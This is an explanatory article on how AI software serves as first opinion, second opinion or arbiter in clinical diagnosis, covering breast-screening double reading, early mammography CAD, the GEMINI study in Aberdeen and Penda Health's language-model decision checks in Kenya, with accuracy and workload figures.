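# AI as First Opinion, Second Opinion or Arbiter in Clinical Diagnosis: Effects on Quality and Cost

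## Three roles for software in a diagnosis, and how to compare them

Diagnostic software takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray image, a tissue slide or a written case history, and returns a judgement: a probable disease, a ranked list of candidates, or a score for how suspicious an image looks. Most of this software now uses artificial intelligence (AI), meaning either neural networks trained on labelled images or large language models trained on text. A clinician usually judges the same patient, and the way the two judgements are combined affects how many diseases are caught, how many healthy people are wrongly flagged and how much of the clinicians' time is used.

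Software can play three basic roles in a diagnosis. It can give the first opinion, which the clinician sees before forming a judgement. It can give a second opinion, either by checking the clinician's decision or by judging the same case separately. Or it can be the arbiter, a third party that decides between two opinions when they differ. A human can also fill this role, ruling between a colleague and a program.

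### Who sees what, when, and whose vote counts

The name of a role does not specify most of its design. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with US physicians, compared AI as first opinion, where the clinician sees the software's output before answering, with AI as second opinion, where the clinician answers and then consults the software. Researchers on decision-making call these workflows "AI-first" and "human-first", as *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explains. The clinician alone decides the diagnosis in both, but the workflows differ in whether the clinician has committed to a view before seeing the software's output.

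In breast screening, software may hold a vote of its own, which makes more arrangements possible.

| Arrangement | What happens, in order | Whose vote counts |
|---|---|---|
| First opinion | The software answers; the clinician sees the answer, then decides | The clinician's |
| Second opinion (advice) | The clinician records a judgement, sees the software's, and may revise | The clinician's |
| Post-decision check | The software reviews a human decision already made and raises an alert only if it detects a possible error | The clinician's, on a second look |
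| Independent reader | The software and one human each judge the case | Both; an arbiter settles disagreements |
| Supporting reader | The software and one human each judge the case; if they disagree, a second human reads it | The software's only when it agrees with the first human |
| Triage | The software scores the case before any human reads it | The humans', if the score sends the case to any |
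| Deferral | The software decides some cases and hands over those that a clinician is more likely to get right | One or the other, case by case |

Small differences in the information people see can change their decisions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms (breast X-rays) that a first reader, sometimes a colleague and sometimes a program, had already marked. The radiologists corrected 13.6% of the first reader's errors when they didn't know which it was and 19.1% when they did, although the images and marks were of the same kind in both cases.

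### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. In screening, recalling a woman means calling her back for further tests, and the recall rate is the share of screened women who are recalled.

In a hypothetical screening programme, 100 of 10,000 women have cancer. A reader flags 80 of those 100, so sensitivity is 80%. The reader also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy women, so specificity is 95%. The recall rate is 5.75% (575 of 10,000 women). About six in seven of the recalled women are healthy, because healthy women far outnumber those with cancer. A design that lowers specificity by one percentage point would therefore send another 99 healthy women for needless tests.

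An interval cancer is one found between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screen, typically because the woman notices a symptom. Some, but not all, of these cancers were visible on the earlier image. Whether a study counts them greatly affects its results. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records of 50,000 women from two London centres with more than three years of follow-up. Two human readers with arbitration caught 92.6% of the cancers that the programme had originally detected at that screen. When interval cancers and those found at the next screen were included, the same readers' sensitivity was 48.0%. Readers with 50% sensitivity in one study may therefore be just as good as readers with 90% in another.

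### Double reading with arbitration

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening because it used two readers and an arbiter long before it used AI. Double reading has been standard practice in Scotland since the national programme began in 1990, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. The National Health Service (NHS) guidance *Breast screening* makes it mandatory in England.

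In England, a first reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, looks at the mammogram and records whether to recall the woman. A second reader does the same. If both clear her, she returns to routine screening. If they disagree, the case goes to a third reader or a small panel. If both want to recall her, most centres do so at once. Services may also arbitrate these agreed recalls under the guidance, which helps where the recall rate is too high.

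*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) provides the best measure of what the second reader adds. It analysed a year of routine data on 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader recalled 38,295 women, or 4.76%. Adding everyone the second reader flagged brought the total to 49,857, or 6.19%, and arbitration then cut it to 32,863, or 4.08%. Two readers and an arbiter recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have. They also found more cancer, because only the second reader had flagged 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected. That share is close to the figure of about 10% that the Royal College of Radiologists tells centres to expect.

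The second readers flagged 11,562 women whom the first readers had cleared, and about one in 18 of these women had a cancer detected. Detecting each extra cancer took nearly 1,300 second reads, plus the arbitrations.

The benefit of finding the 627 cancers is less certain. They were smaller than the rest (invasive tumours averaged 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm) and more often ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Catching such lesions early may save lives, but it may also mean treating women for something that would never have harmed them. The single-reader programme was also hypothetical, which is another reason for caution. The first readers knew that a colleague would read the same cases after them, and might have recalled more women had they been working alone.

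The arbiters caused the fall in recalls. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 Dutch mammograms and found that the second reader's additional recalls raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, but also raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. A second reader can catch more cancers but can also raise more false alarms, so a programme needs a way to filter those out.

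According to the NHS guidance, however, arbitration can raise only the specificity of the reading, not its sensitivity. A cancer that both readers clear never reaches the arbiter, whether that arbiter is a person or a program. Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, ran an early deep-learning system on 2,257 German examinations that had already ended in recall. At the cutoff they chose, its scores would have prevented 30.1% of the false-positive recalls. Sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, because the system dismissed 17 of the 295 malignant lesions that the humans had recalled. These results were calculated from old images, and no panel saw the scores.

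"Double reading with arbitration" also means different things in different places:

- The European Commission, in its guideline document on double reading, separates arbitration by a third reader from consensus, in which the two readers talk the case over.
- In Germany both readers and a third physician meet, and Kerschke and colleagues report that these conferences take in up to 25% of all examinations.
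- Sweden and Norway send even agreed recalls to a consensus meeting, whereas England usually does not, according to Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*.
- Practice varies within one country too. Of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, two arbitrated every recall, and in four the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

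A program that replaces a reader works under whichever of these rules the local service uses, so a result from one service may not hold at another.

### Why independence matters

In another invented example, 100 screened women have cancer, and each of two readers, working alone, finds 80 of them. If the readers' errors are independent, both find the same 64 women (80% of 80), each finds 16 that the other misses, and both miss 4. The programme recalls the 64 and sends the 32 found by only one reader to arbitration. If the arbiter upholds three quarters of those 32, the programme recalls another 24, for a total of 88.

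If the second reader copies the first in half the cases and judges independently in the rest, the pair finds 80% in the copied half, the same as one reader, and 88% in the other half. The total falls to 84%. If the second reader always copies, it falls to 80%.

| Second reader | Both find | Only one finds | Neither finds | Found after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 88 |
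| Copies in half the cases | 72 | 16 | 12 | 84 |
| Always copies | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The second reader finds 80 cancers in every row. A second read helps only when the readers differ, and copying removes those differences. A second reader who always copies the first therefore adds the cost of another read without changing the results.

Screening programmes can prevent copying by hiding the first reader's decision from the second, which is called "blinding". The two readers' errors are still not statistically independent, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, studied only blinded pairs. Among 5,577 women at repeat screens whose cancer was detected at that screen, at the next one or in between, both readers recalled 2,564, one reader recalled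 549, and neither recalled 2,464. Individually, the two readers recalled about 50% and 52% of these women. If their errors had been independent, exactly one reader would have caught about 2,790 of the cancers, and both would have missed only about 1,340. Many of the 2,464 joint misses probably showed little or nothing on the image, since the count includes cancers found years later. Even so, the invented example overstates the benefit of a second reader.

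Gommers and colleagues modelled this overlap. Each reader *j* has a general tendency to recall, *r*, and each case *k* has a level of suspiciousness, *C*, that is the same for every reader. The probability of a recall is exp(*q*) / (1 + exp(*q*)), where *q = r + C*. Errors are nearly independent if *C* hardly varies between cases, and two readers miss more of the same cancers as it varies more. The model uses separate values for cancers and healthy cases. Gommers and colleagues used it to test whether screening programmes would benefit from pairing readers with opposite error rates, and found that this was no better than pairing at random. A software program might be a more useful partner than another human if it misses different cancers, but that has to be measured for each program.

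*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers across 1,119,191 English women. Only 34.2% of the second reads were blinded. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screen, an unblinded second reader agreed 74.7% of the time and a blinded one 69.8%. Blinding made no difference when the first reader had cleared her. Second readers thus copied only recalls, and the effect was far smaller than in the invented example. Because an agreed recall usually skips arbitration, copying mainly let false alarms through. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer with unblinded reading and 22.1% with blinded reading. Cancer detection did not clearly differ between the two methods.

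This comparison was observational. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they could not have known what the second reader would decide, so differences between centres must explain part of the result. The study uses the same CO-OPS trial records as Quinn and colleagues and the analysis of 805,206 women, so the three are not independent confirmations. Blinding appeared to matter more in a Dutch programme without arbitration cited by Cooper and colleagues, where sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without.

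De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) found in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* that, across 83,265 Scottish examinations, second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. A junior clinician might treat a well-regarded program the same way.

Software can also lose its independence. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave language models 61 published case records, first alone and then with a clinician's reasoning attached. The models were told to do their own analysis, but their lists of diagnoses had at least three items in common with the clinician's in 93.5% of runs with the reasoning attached, up from 65.8% without it. Good reasoning from an expert helped, partly because the expert's list already contained the answer. When the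 clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average across 21 model configurations. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A hospital that wants a real second opinion from a language model should probably ask for it before showing the model the doctor's view.

### Names for the ways advice goes wrong

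Automation bias is accepting a machine's wrong advice, even when one's own judgement was right. Anchoring is being pulled towards the first opinion one sees, even without fully adopting it. For example, a pathologist has anchored if they would have estimated 20% tumour cells on their own but settle on 35% after seeing a program's figure of 60%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured a moderate anchoring effect that grew stronger under time pressure.

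Disuse, the opposite failure, means ignoring machine advice that is right. A report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of this problem, called "automation neglect", by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The 227 radiologists in the study gave too little weight to a good program's advice, and on average they were no more accurate with its help.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports two rates that help separate these failures. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that the clinician corrects after seeing the software's advice. The misleading rate is the share of initially right diagnoses that the clinician abandons for a wrong one after seeing the advice. Calculating either rate requires a record of the clinician's initial diagnosis. A second-opinion design routinely produces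 this record but a first-opinion design does not, so researchers studying the latter need a comparison group of clinicians working without the software. A hospital that has already switched to a first-opinion design therefore has no easy way to tell whether its staff have become complacent.

### Counting the work

The disagreements that make a second reader useful also cost money, because someone has to settle them. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For each 0.1 drop in a pair's kappa, the share of cases going to the arbiter rose by about 0.9 percentage points.

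Reading workload per case, in units of one ordinary read, is:

**workload = first reads + second reads + (arbitration rate × arbitration weight)**

The arbitration weight is the number of ordinary reads that take as long as one arbitration. Warren and colleagues use five, which they call a simplified assumption. A panel can take more staff time than a single arbiter because it occupies two or three people at once. In the CO-OPS trial, 33 of the 46 centres used panels.

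Suppose that a programme arbitrates 4% of cases and that each arbitration counts as five reads. Its workload is 1 + 1 + (0.04 × 5) = 2.20 reads per woman. Software then replaces the second reader and disagrees with the first reader more often than the human second reader did, so arbitration rises to 9%. Although arbitrations have more than doubled, the workload falls by about a third, to 1 + 0 + (0.09 × 5) = 1.45 reads per woman.

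The saving disappears if arbitration is slow enough. Write *a* for the old arbitration rate, *b* for the new one and *w* for the weight. The two designs take equal work when

2 + *aw* = 1 + *bw*

which gives

**break-even weight = 1 / (new arbitration rate − old arbitration rate)**

In the invented programme, the break-even weight is 1 / 0.05, or 20, so software saves human work as long as one arbitration takes less time than 20 ordinary reads. If the arbitration rate does not rise, software saves work however long an arbitration takes. Warren and colleagues found that the rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at another, which gives break-even weights of about 18 and 40.

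Software fees lower the threshold. If the fee per case is a fraction *f* of the cost of an ordinary read, the 1 in the formula's numerator becomes 1 − *f*. Software that costs as much per case as a human reader therefore saves nothing unless it also reduces arbitration. Cases that the software cannot process, such as women with breast implants in the study by Warren and colleagues, still need two human readers.

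The formula also gives every minute of reading equal weight, which is not quite right in England. A single arbiter there should be an experienced reader, ideally with at least two years in breast screening, who also takes part in the assessment clinics. Replacing second readers with software can therefore save the time of staff who are easier to find but add work for arbiters, who are the hardest to replace. The formula leaves out the work that follows a decision to recall, too. A design that saves reads but recalls one more woman in every hundred adds work at the assessment clinic, where those women have further imaging and, in some cases, a biopsy.

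## Software checks the readers' decision: from early mammography prompts to the GEMINI study

Software began checking radiologists' work on a large scale in the United States after the Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. CAD gave a limited second opinion. The radiologist first read the mammogram alone, then displayed the software's marks over possible tumours and specks of calcium. The radiologist looked again at each marked spot but could ignore any of the marks.

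Payment probably did more than evidence to spread CAD. In 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

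### Marks for a lone reader

Laboratory tests had shown that CAD could help radiologists find more cancers, but its main problem was that it also led them to recall more healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The radiologists recognised the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software's marks and 42.1% with them, but their recall rate for healthy women also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 73 of the 89 healthy women, so the marks gave radiologists little help in deciding whom to recall.

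Results from ordinary clinics were worse. Criticism of CAD grew after a 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis (Yee, 2008, *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*). Fenton's team followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, during which time seven of them installed CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that difference, since only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer. The detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms.

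Defenders of CAD could reply that this was early software, used on film by people still learning it. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) pointed to another American study of 231,221 mammograms, whose results favoured CAD for a single reader.

Lehman and colleagues then repeated the comparison on digital images. They analysed 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

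| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance, and finding more ductal carcinoma in situ is an uncertain benefit. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain them. By then CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

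Much of CAD's failure comes from how many false marks it makes for each extra cancer it finds. Lehman and colleagues calculate that if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, as its strongest supporters assumed, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. A person who does this all day will probably start dismissing marks by habit, including the rare one that points to a missed cancer. Lehman and colleagues also cite a large reader study in which the marks had no overall influence on radiologists.

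CAD can also do harm by failing to mark a lesion. In another cited reader study, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. This may be why, among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. That finding is less reliable than the main result because these radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their examinations, and the few they read without it may have been unusual.

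The two American studies differ on recalls. Fenton's team found more with CAD, while Lehman and colleagues found no increase. Perhaps radiologists acted on the false marks at first and later learned to ignore them, but the studies covered different facilities and imaging technology, so they cannot confirm this.

Modern neural networks are far more accurate than the CAD of that period, so their marks might help a lone reader more. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, tested this in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. They noted that prospective evidence from such settings was still limited.

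### The CADET II trial

A British trial, CADET II, seemed to contradict the American results. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports how a team under Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 28,723 women in the third group. Because both methods were used on the same women, differences between patients could not distort the comparison.

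Double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers in this group and single reading with CAD found 198, but the two methods disagreed on many of the cancers. If at least one method found each of the 227 cancers, then both found 170, double reading found another 29, and single reading with CAD found the other 28. A follow-up analysis described in Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* also found that each method caught cancers that the other missed.

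The single reader with CAD recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a difference of five women per thousand. One or two arbiters settled the double readers' disagreements, as NEJM Clinician notes, but nobody reviewed the single reader's recalls. Gilbert told Yee that services using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls low.

The British and American results conflict less than they appear to. The American studies compared a lone reader using CAD with one working unaided. CADET II compared a lone reader using CAD with two readers. Because it had no group in which one person read unaided, it can't show how much CAD's marks contributed. Its results may be partly due to the readers, who had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection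 (CAD) as good as double reading*.

Readers in CADET II had also trained for the task, with four days of instruction that included two days of practice on old films. In an earlier study by the same group, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), readers learned to dismiss false marks during a two-month training period. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say* reports that a Spanish centre later adopted single reading with CAD after finding that it worked as well as double reading, but only with experienced radiologists.

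The brand of software does not explain the difference between the countries. CADET II and all seven CAD facilities in Fenton's study used versions of ImageChecker, though the facilities' version was older. Skilled readers with proper training seem to have benefited more from a similar product.

Even so, the British design did not pay for itself. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used the trial's results to cost a switch from double reading to single reading with CAD. For a large screening unit, the change per 1,000 women was:

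| Item | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Reading time | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£475 |
| Maintenance | +£144 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Assessing the extra women recalled | +£764 |
| **Total** | **+£227** |

The cost of the extra recalls alone offset about two thirds of the saving in reading time. In the smallest units, where the cost of the equipment is spread over fewer women, the total rose to £590. CAD would have saved money in large and average units if the gap in recall rates had been 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5. The model excludes the cost of arbitration, which makes double reading look somewhat cheaper than it is.

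### An alert after the decision

Later software checked the readers' decision after they had made it. It scored the whole examination and raised an alert only about women the readers had cleared, instead of marking spots on nearly every image. Clinics in Hungary phased in such a check. According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, it found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, and staff had to reread 7–11% of cases. Germany's PRAIM study combined a similar alert with triage, and a clinic network in Kenya has used language models to check decisions in general practice.

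Aberdeen tried the idea in 2023, in a study called GEMINI, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe. The software was Mia, a commercial neural network made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. Each case went through these steps:

1. The centre's staff carried out double reading and arbitration as usual, without seeing Mia's result.
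2. Mia scored the same images between 0 and 1 and recommended recall if the score passed a set threshold.
3. If the readers had decided to recall the woman, she went to the assessment clinic as usual. If they and Mia had both cleared her, she returned to routine screening.
4. If they had cleared her but Mia recommended recall, two or three senior readers looked at the case again, with up to three suspicious regions outlined on the images. They had instructions to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious ones.

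The first readers never saw Mia's output, so they could not anchor on it or copy it. They knew about the study and might have relaxed because a check would follow, but there is no sign that they did. Routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, more than the 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. However, delays to screening during the pandemic could explain some of that rise, and seven months is a short time for complacency to appear.

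Of the 10,889 women in the analysis, Mia flagged 1,345 whom the readers had cleared. The panel recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the check increased the number found by 10.4%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women screened.

For each extra cancer, the panel therefore carried out about 122 reviews (1,345 / 11) and recalled five women. The Dutch second readers in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* made about 1,200 reads and 7.5 recalls for each extra cancer. Each GEMINI review occupied two or three people, so the Aberdeen panel made between 245 and 367 individual reads for each extra cancer, still less than a third of the Dutch number. The Dutch second readers also had an easier task, because they were looking for cancers that only one person had missed, while at least two had missed the extra cancers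 found with Mia.

In four of the 11 cases, one of the two readers had wanted to recall the woman, but the arbiter had overruled that reader. Both readers had cleared the other seven, so arbitration could not have caught them.

Seven of the 11 extra cancers were invasive. The other four were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), three of them high-grade, the type more likely to become invasive. DCIS made up 36% of the extra cancers, compared with 22% of those found by routine reading, but 11 cases are too few to conclude much from the difference.

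### How the panel handled 1,345 alerts

A member of the study team timed the reviews with a stopwatch.

| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| Over 2 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, roughly as long as an ordinary read. The midpoints of the time bands give a total of nearly 12 hours, or a little over an hour of panel time per extra cancer. With two or three people on the panel, each extra cancer took between two and just over three hours of senior staff time.

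The panel dismissed 1,290 of the alerts. In 53.6% of these cases, earlier mammograms showed that the suspicious area had not changed noticeably. In another 30.2% the outlined region looked benign, and in 7.0% Mia had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Surgical scars accounted for 2.6%, and in 2.4% the panel could see no lesion.

The panel's most common reason for dismissing an alert, given for roughly 690 of them, was that nothing had changed since the woman's previous mammograms. Human readers compare new images with earlier ones, whereas Mia analysed only the current images. A version that could also use earlier images might avoid many of these alerts, but it might also miss a slow-growing cancer.

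De Vries and colleagues take the quick dismissals as evidence that senior readers were willing to overrule the software. The panel rejected 96% of the alerts, so it did not accept the software's advice blindly. But some of the 1,290 women may have had a cancer that Mia had correctly flagged, and only follow-up will show how many. The radiologists who used CAD also became good at dismissing its marks.

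### Paying for the check

Used alone, the check can only add work. In GEMINI it raised the number of human reads by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The 6% is based on one person reviewing each alert. With the panels of two or three that Aberdeen used, the increase in reads is about 12% or 18%.

De Vries and colleagues calculated that, at the next stricter threshold, Mia would have flagged 896 women instead of 1,345, and the panel would have recalled 45 and found 10 cancers. The threshold in use therefore took 449 more reviews and 10 more recalls to find one additional cancer, compared with an average of 122 reviews per cancer overall.

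The alternative is to save reads elsewhere, as GEMINI's main design does by combining the check with Mia as a supporting reader. Mia can replace the second human reader only when it agrees with the first that a woman can be cleared. If the first reader wants a recall, a second person reads the mammogram even when Mia agrees. Because every woman in the study still had two human readers, de Vries and colleagues could work out afterwards which reads, recalls and cancer detections this rule would have removed.

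On its own, the rule would have removed 37% of human reads and 12.2% of recalls without losing any of the 106 cancers. Recalls fall because second readers raise fewer false alarms. With the check added, recalls fall by only 0.8%, but cancer detection rises by 10.4%. Human reads then fall by 31% if one person reviews each alert, 25% if two do and 19% if three do.

The study compared 17 designs: two versions of the check, five of the supporting reader and ten combinations. The table shows the main ones, assuming one person per review. Only the first design in the table was in live use.

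| Design | Cancers detected | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone, threshold in use | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Check alone, stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Mia replaces the second reader when it and the first reader both clear | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Mia replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Main design (first and third rows combined) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
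| Three similar combinations at other thresholds | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |

A service short of assessment appointments might prefer one of the three combinations in the last row, which missed one or two of the 11 extra cancers but led to fewer recalls. The remaining combinations increased both detection and recalls.

These workload figures count an arbitration as one read, although arbitration takes about twice as long at the Aberdeen centre. They also leave out the cost of the software.

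### What GEMINI leaves open

The extra cancers are real, since the panel found them in live use. But because there were only 11, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 women. Statistical tests showed that the main design detected more cancer than double reading, even when de Vries and colleagues assumed nine extra cancers instead of 11.

The savings come from a simulation, so no first reader in Aberdeen worked knowing that Mia would often be the only second opinion. A reader who knew this might recall more women out of caution, or might rely on the software and look less carefully. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation can't account for such changes.

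The main design has another weakness because it uses one program in two roles. If the first reader and Mia both miss a cancer, no second person sees the images. The later check wouldn't send the case to the panel either, because it uses the same score with a stricter threshold. None of the 106 cancers found by routine reading would have been missed this way, but zero in 106 is still compatible with a true loss of up to about 3%.

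Mia could not process 1,260 of the examinations it received, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use. Those women would still need two human readers, which lowers the 31% saving to about 28% across everyone whose images go to the software. Another 4,992 women did not get the software check because a coding error timed out a computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Their recall and cancer rates were close to those of the other women, so the error probably did not bias the results, but a service that had already cut some of its second readers would need a plan for such failures.

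The same threshold may also produce different recall rates over time. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of women in GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same centre. Kheiron had advised recalibrating it before the study began, but there was no time. The centre also postponed changes to its mammography machines during the study, because earlier work had shown that such changes could alter Mia's performance. A service using the software for years could not postpone upgrades indefinitely.

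GEMINI covered one product in one Scottish region. Kheiron, now part of DeepHealth, helped to run the study and has staff among the paper's authors. The university and health service researchers analysed the data in a secure workspace that the company could not enter, and they had fixed all 17 designs before collecting any data. These safeguards limit the scope for choosing a flattering result, but they do not replace a test by an unconnected group. A UK-wide trial called EDITH is to follow, according to SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026).

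The three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available. It should show how many cancers the readers and Mia both missed, and how many of the 1,290 dismissed alerts were correct. A larger study is needed to tell whether finding the 11 cancers early spared those women a later, more serious diagnosis, because one extra cancer per 1,000 women is too few to show up clearly in a single centre's interval-cancer rate.

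## Software checks decisions in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check most of its clinicians' decisions, from the tests they order to the medicines they prescribe. This is a wider range than in GEMINI, where software checked one kind of decision about one kind of image. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and often have no senior colleague to ask.

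### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool is called AI Consult. The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the version that replaced it in January 2025, which runs in the background of every visit:

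1. The clinical officer types the patient's complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines into separate fields of the electronic record.
2. Each time the officer leaves one of these fields, the system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of problems that deserve each colour of alert.
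3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may click or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer decides whether to change anything. If so, the model checks the new version.

In one case an officer prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. The model returned a red alert and the officer removed the drug. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described another case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital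 heart defect.

At first, Penda ran the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The check now runs after the officer records a decision but, ideally, before the patient hears it.

The model works only from the officer's notes, so it can't correct for a symptom the officer never asked about. It also receives the officer's diagnosis before judging the case, and the experiment by Lopez and colleagues suggests that this could make it more likely to repeat the officer's mistakes.

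### Setting the alert threshold

As with CAD's false marks, too many alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss even the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. But a tool that rarely shows red will miss errors.

Penda adjusts the alert threshold by rewording its instructions to the model. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts that officers would have had to change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed that rule. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse, because a diagnosis made without them is unsafe. The green tick also mattered, because without it officers waited in case an alert was coming.

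Korom and colleagues later had physicians rate a sample of visits for errors. These ratings show how well the colours separated good decisions from bad ones. The table gives the share of visits with an error, by the colour of the model's last check in that category.

| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
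| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

For diagnosis, the error rate was more than twice as high when the final alert was red as when it was green. For tests, the colours did not predict errors. The physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended in green and in about two thirds of those that ended in red. If Penda made yellow alerts interrupt the officer too, the interruptions would flag many more real errors, but nearly half of those about treatment would concern plans that the physicians thought acceptable.

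### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers at 15 clinics. The model ran for the other half without showing them its alerts, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

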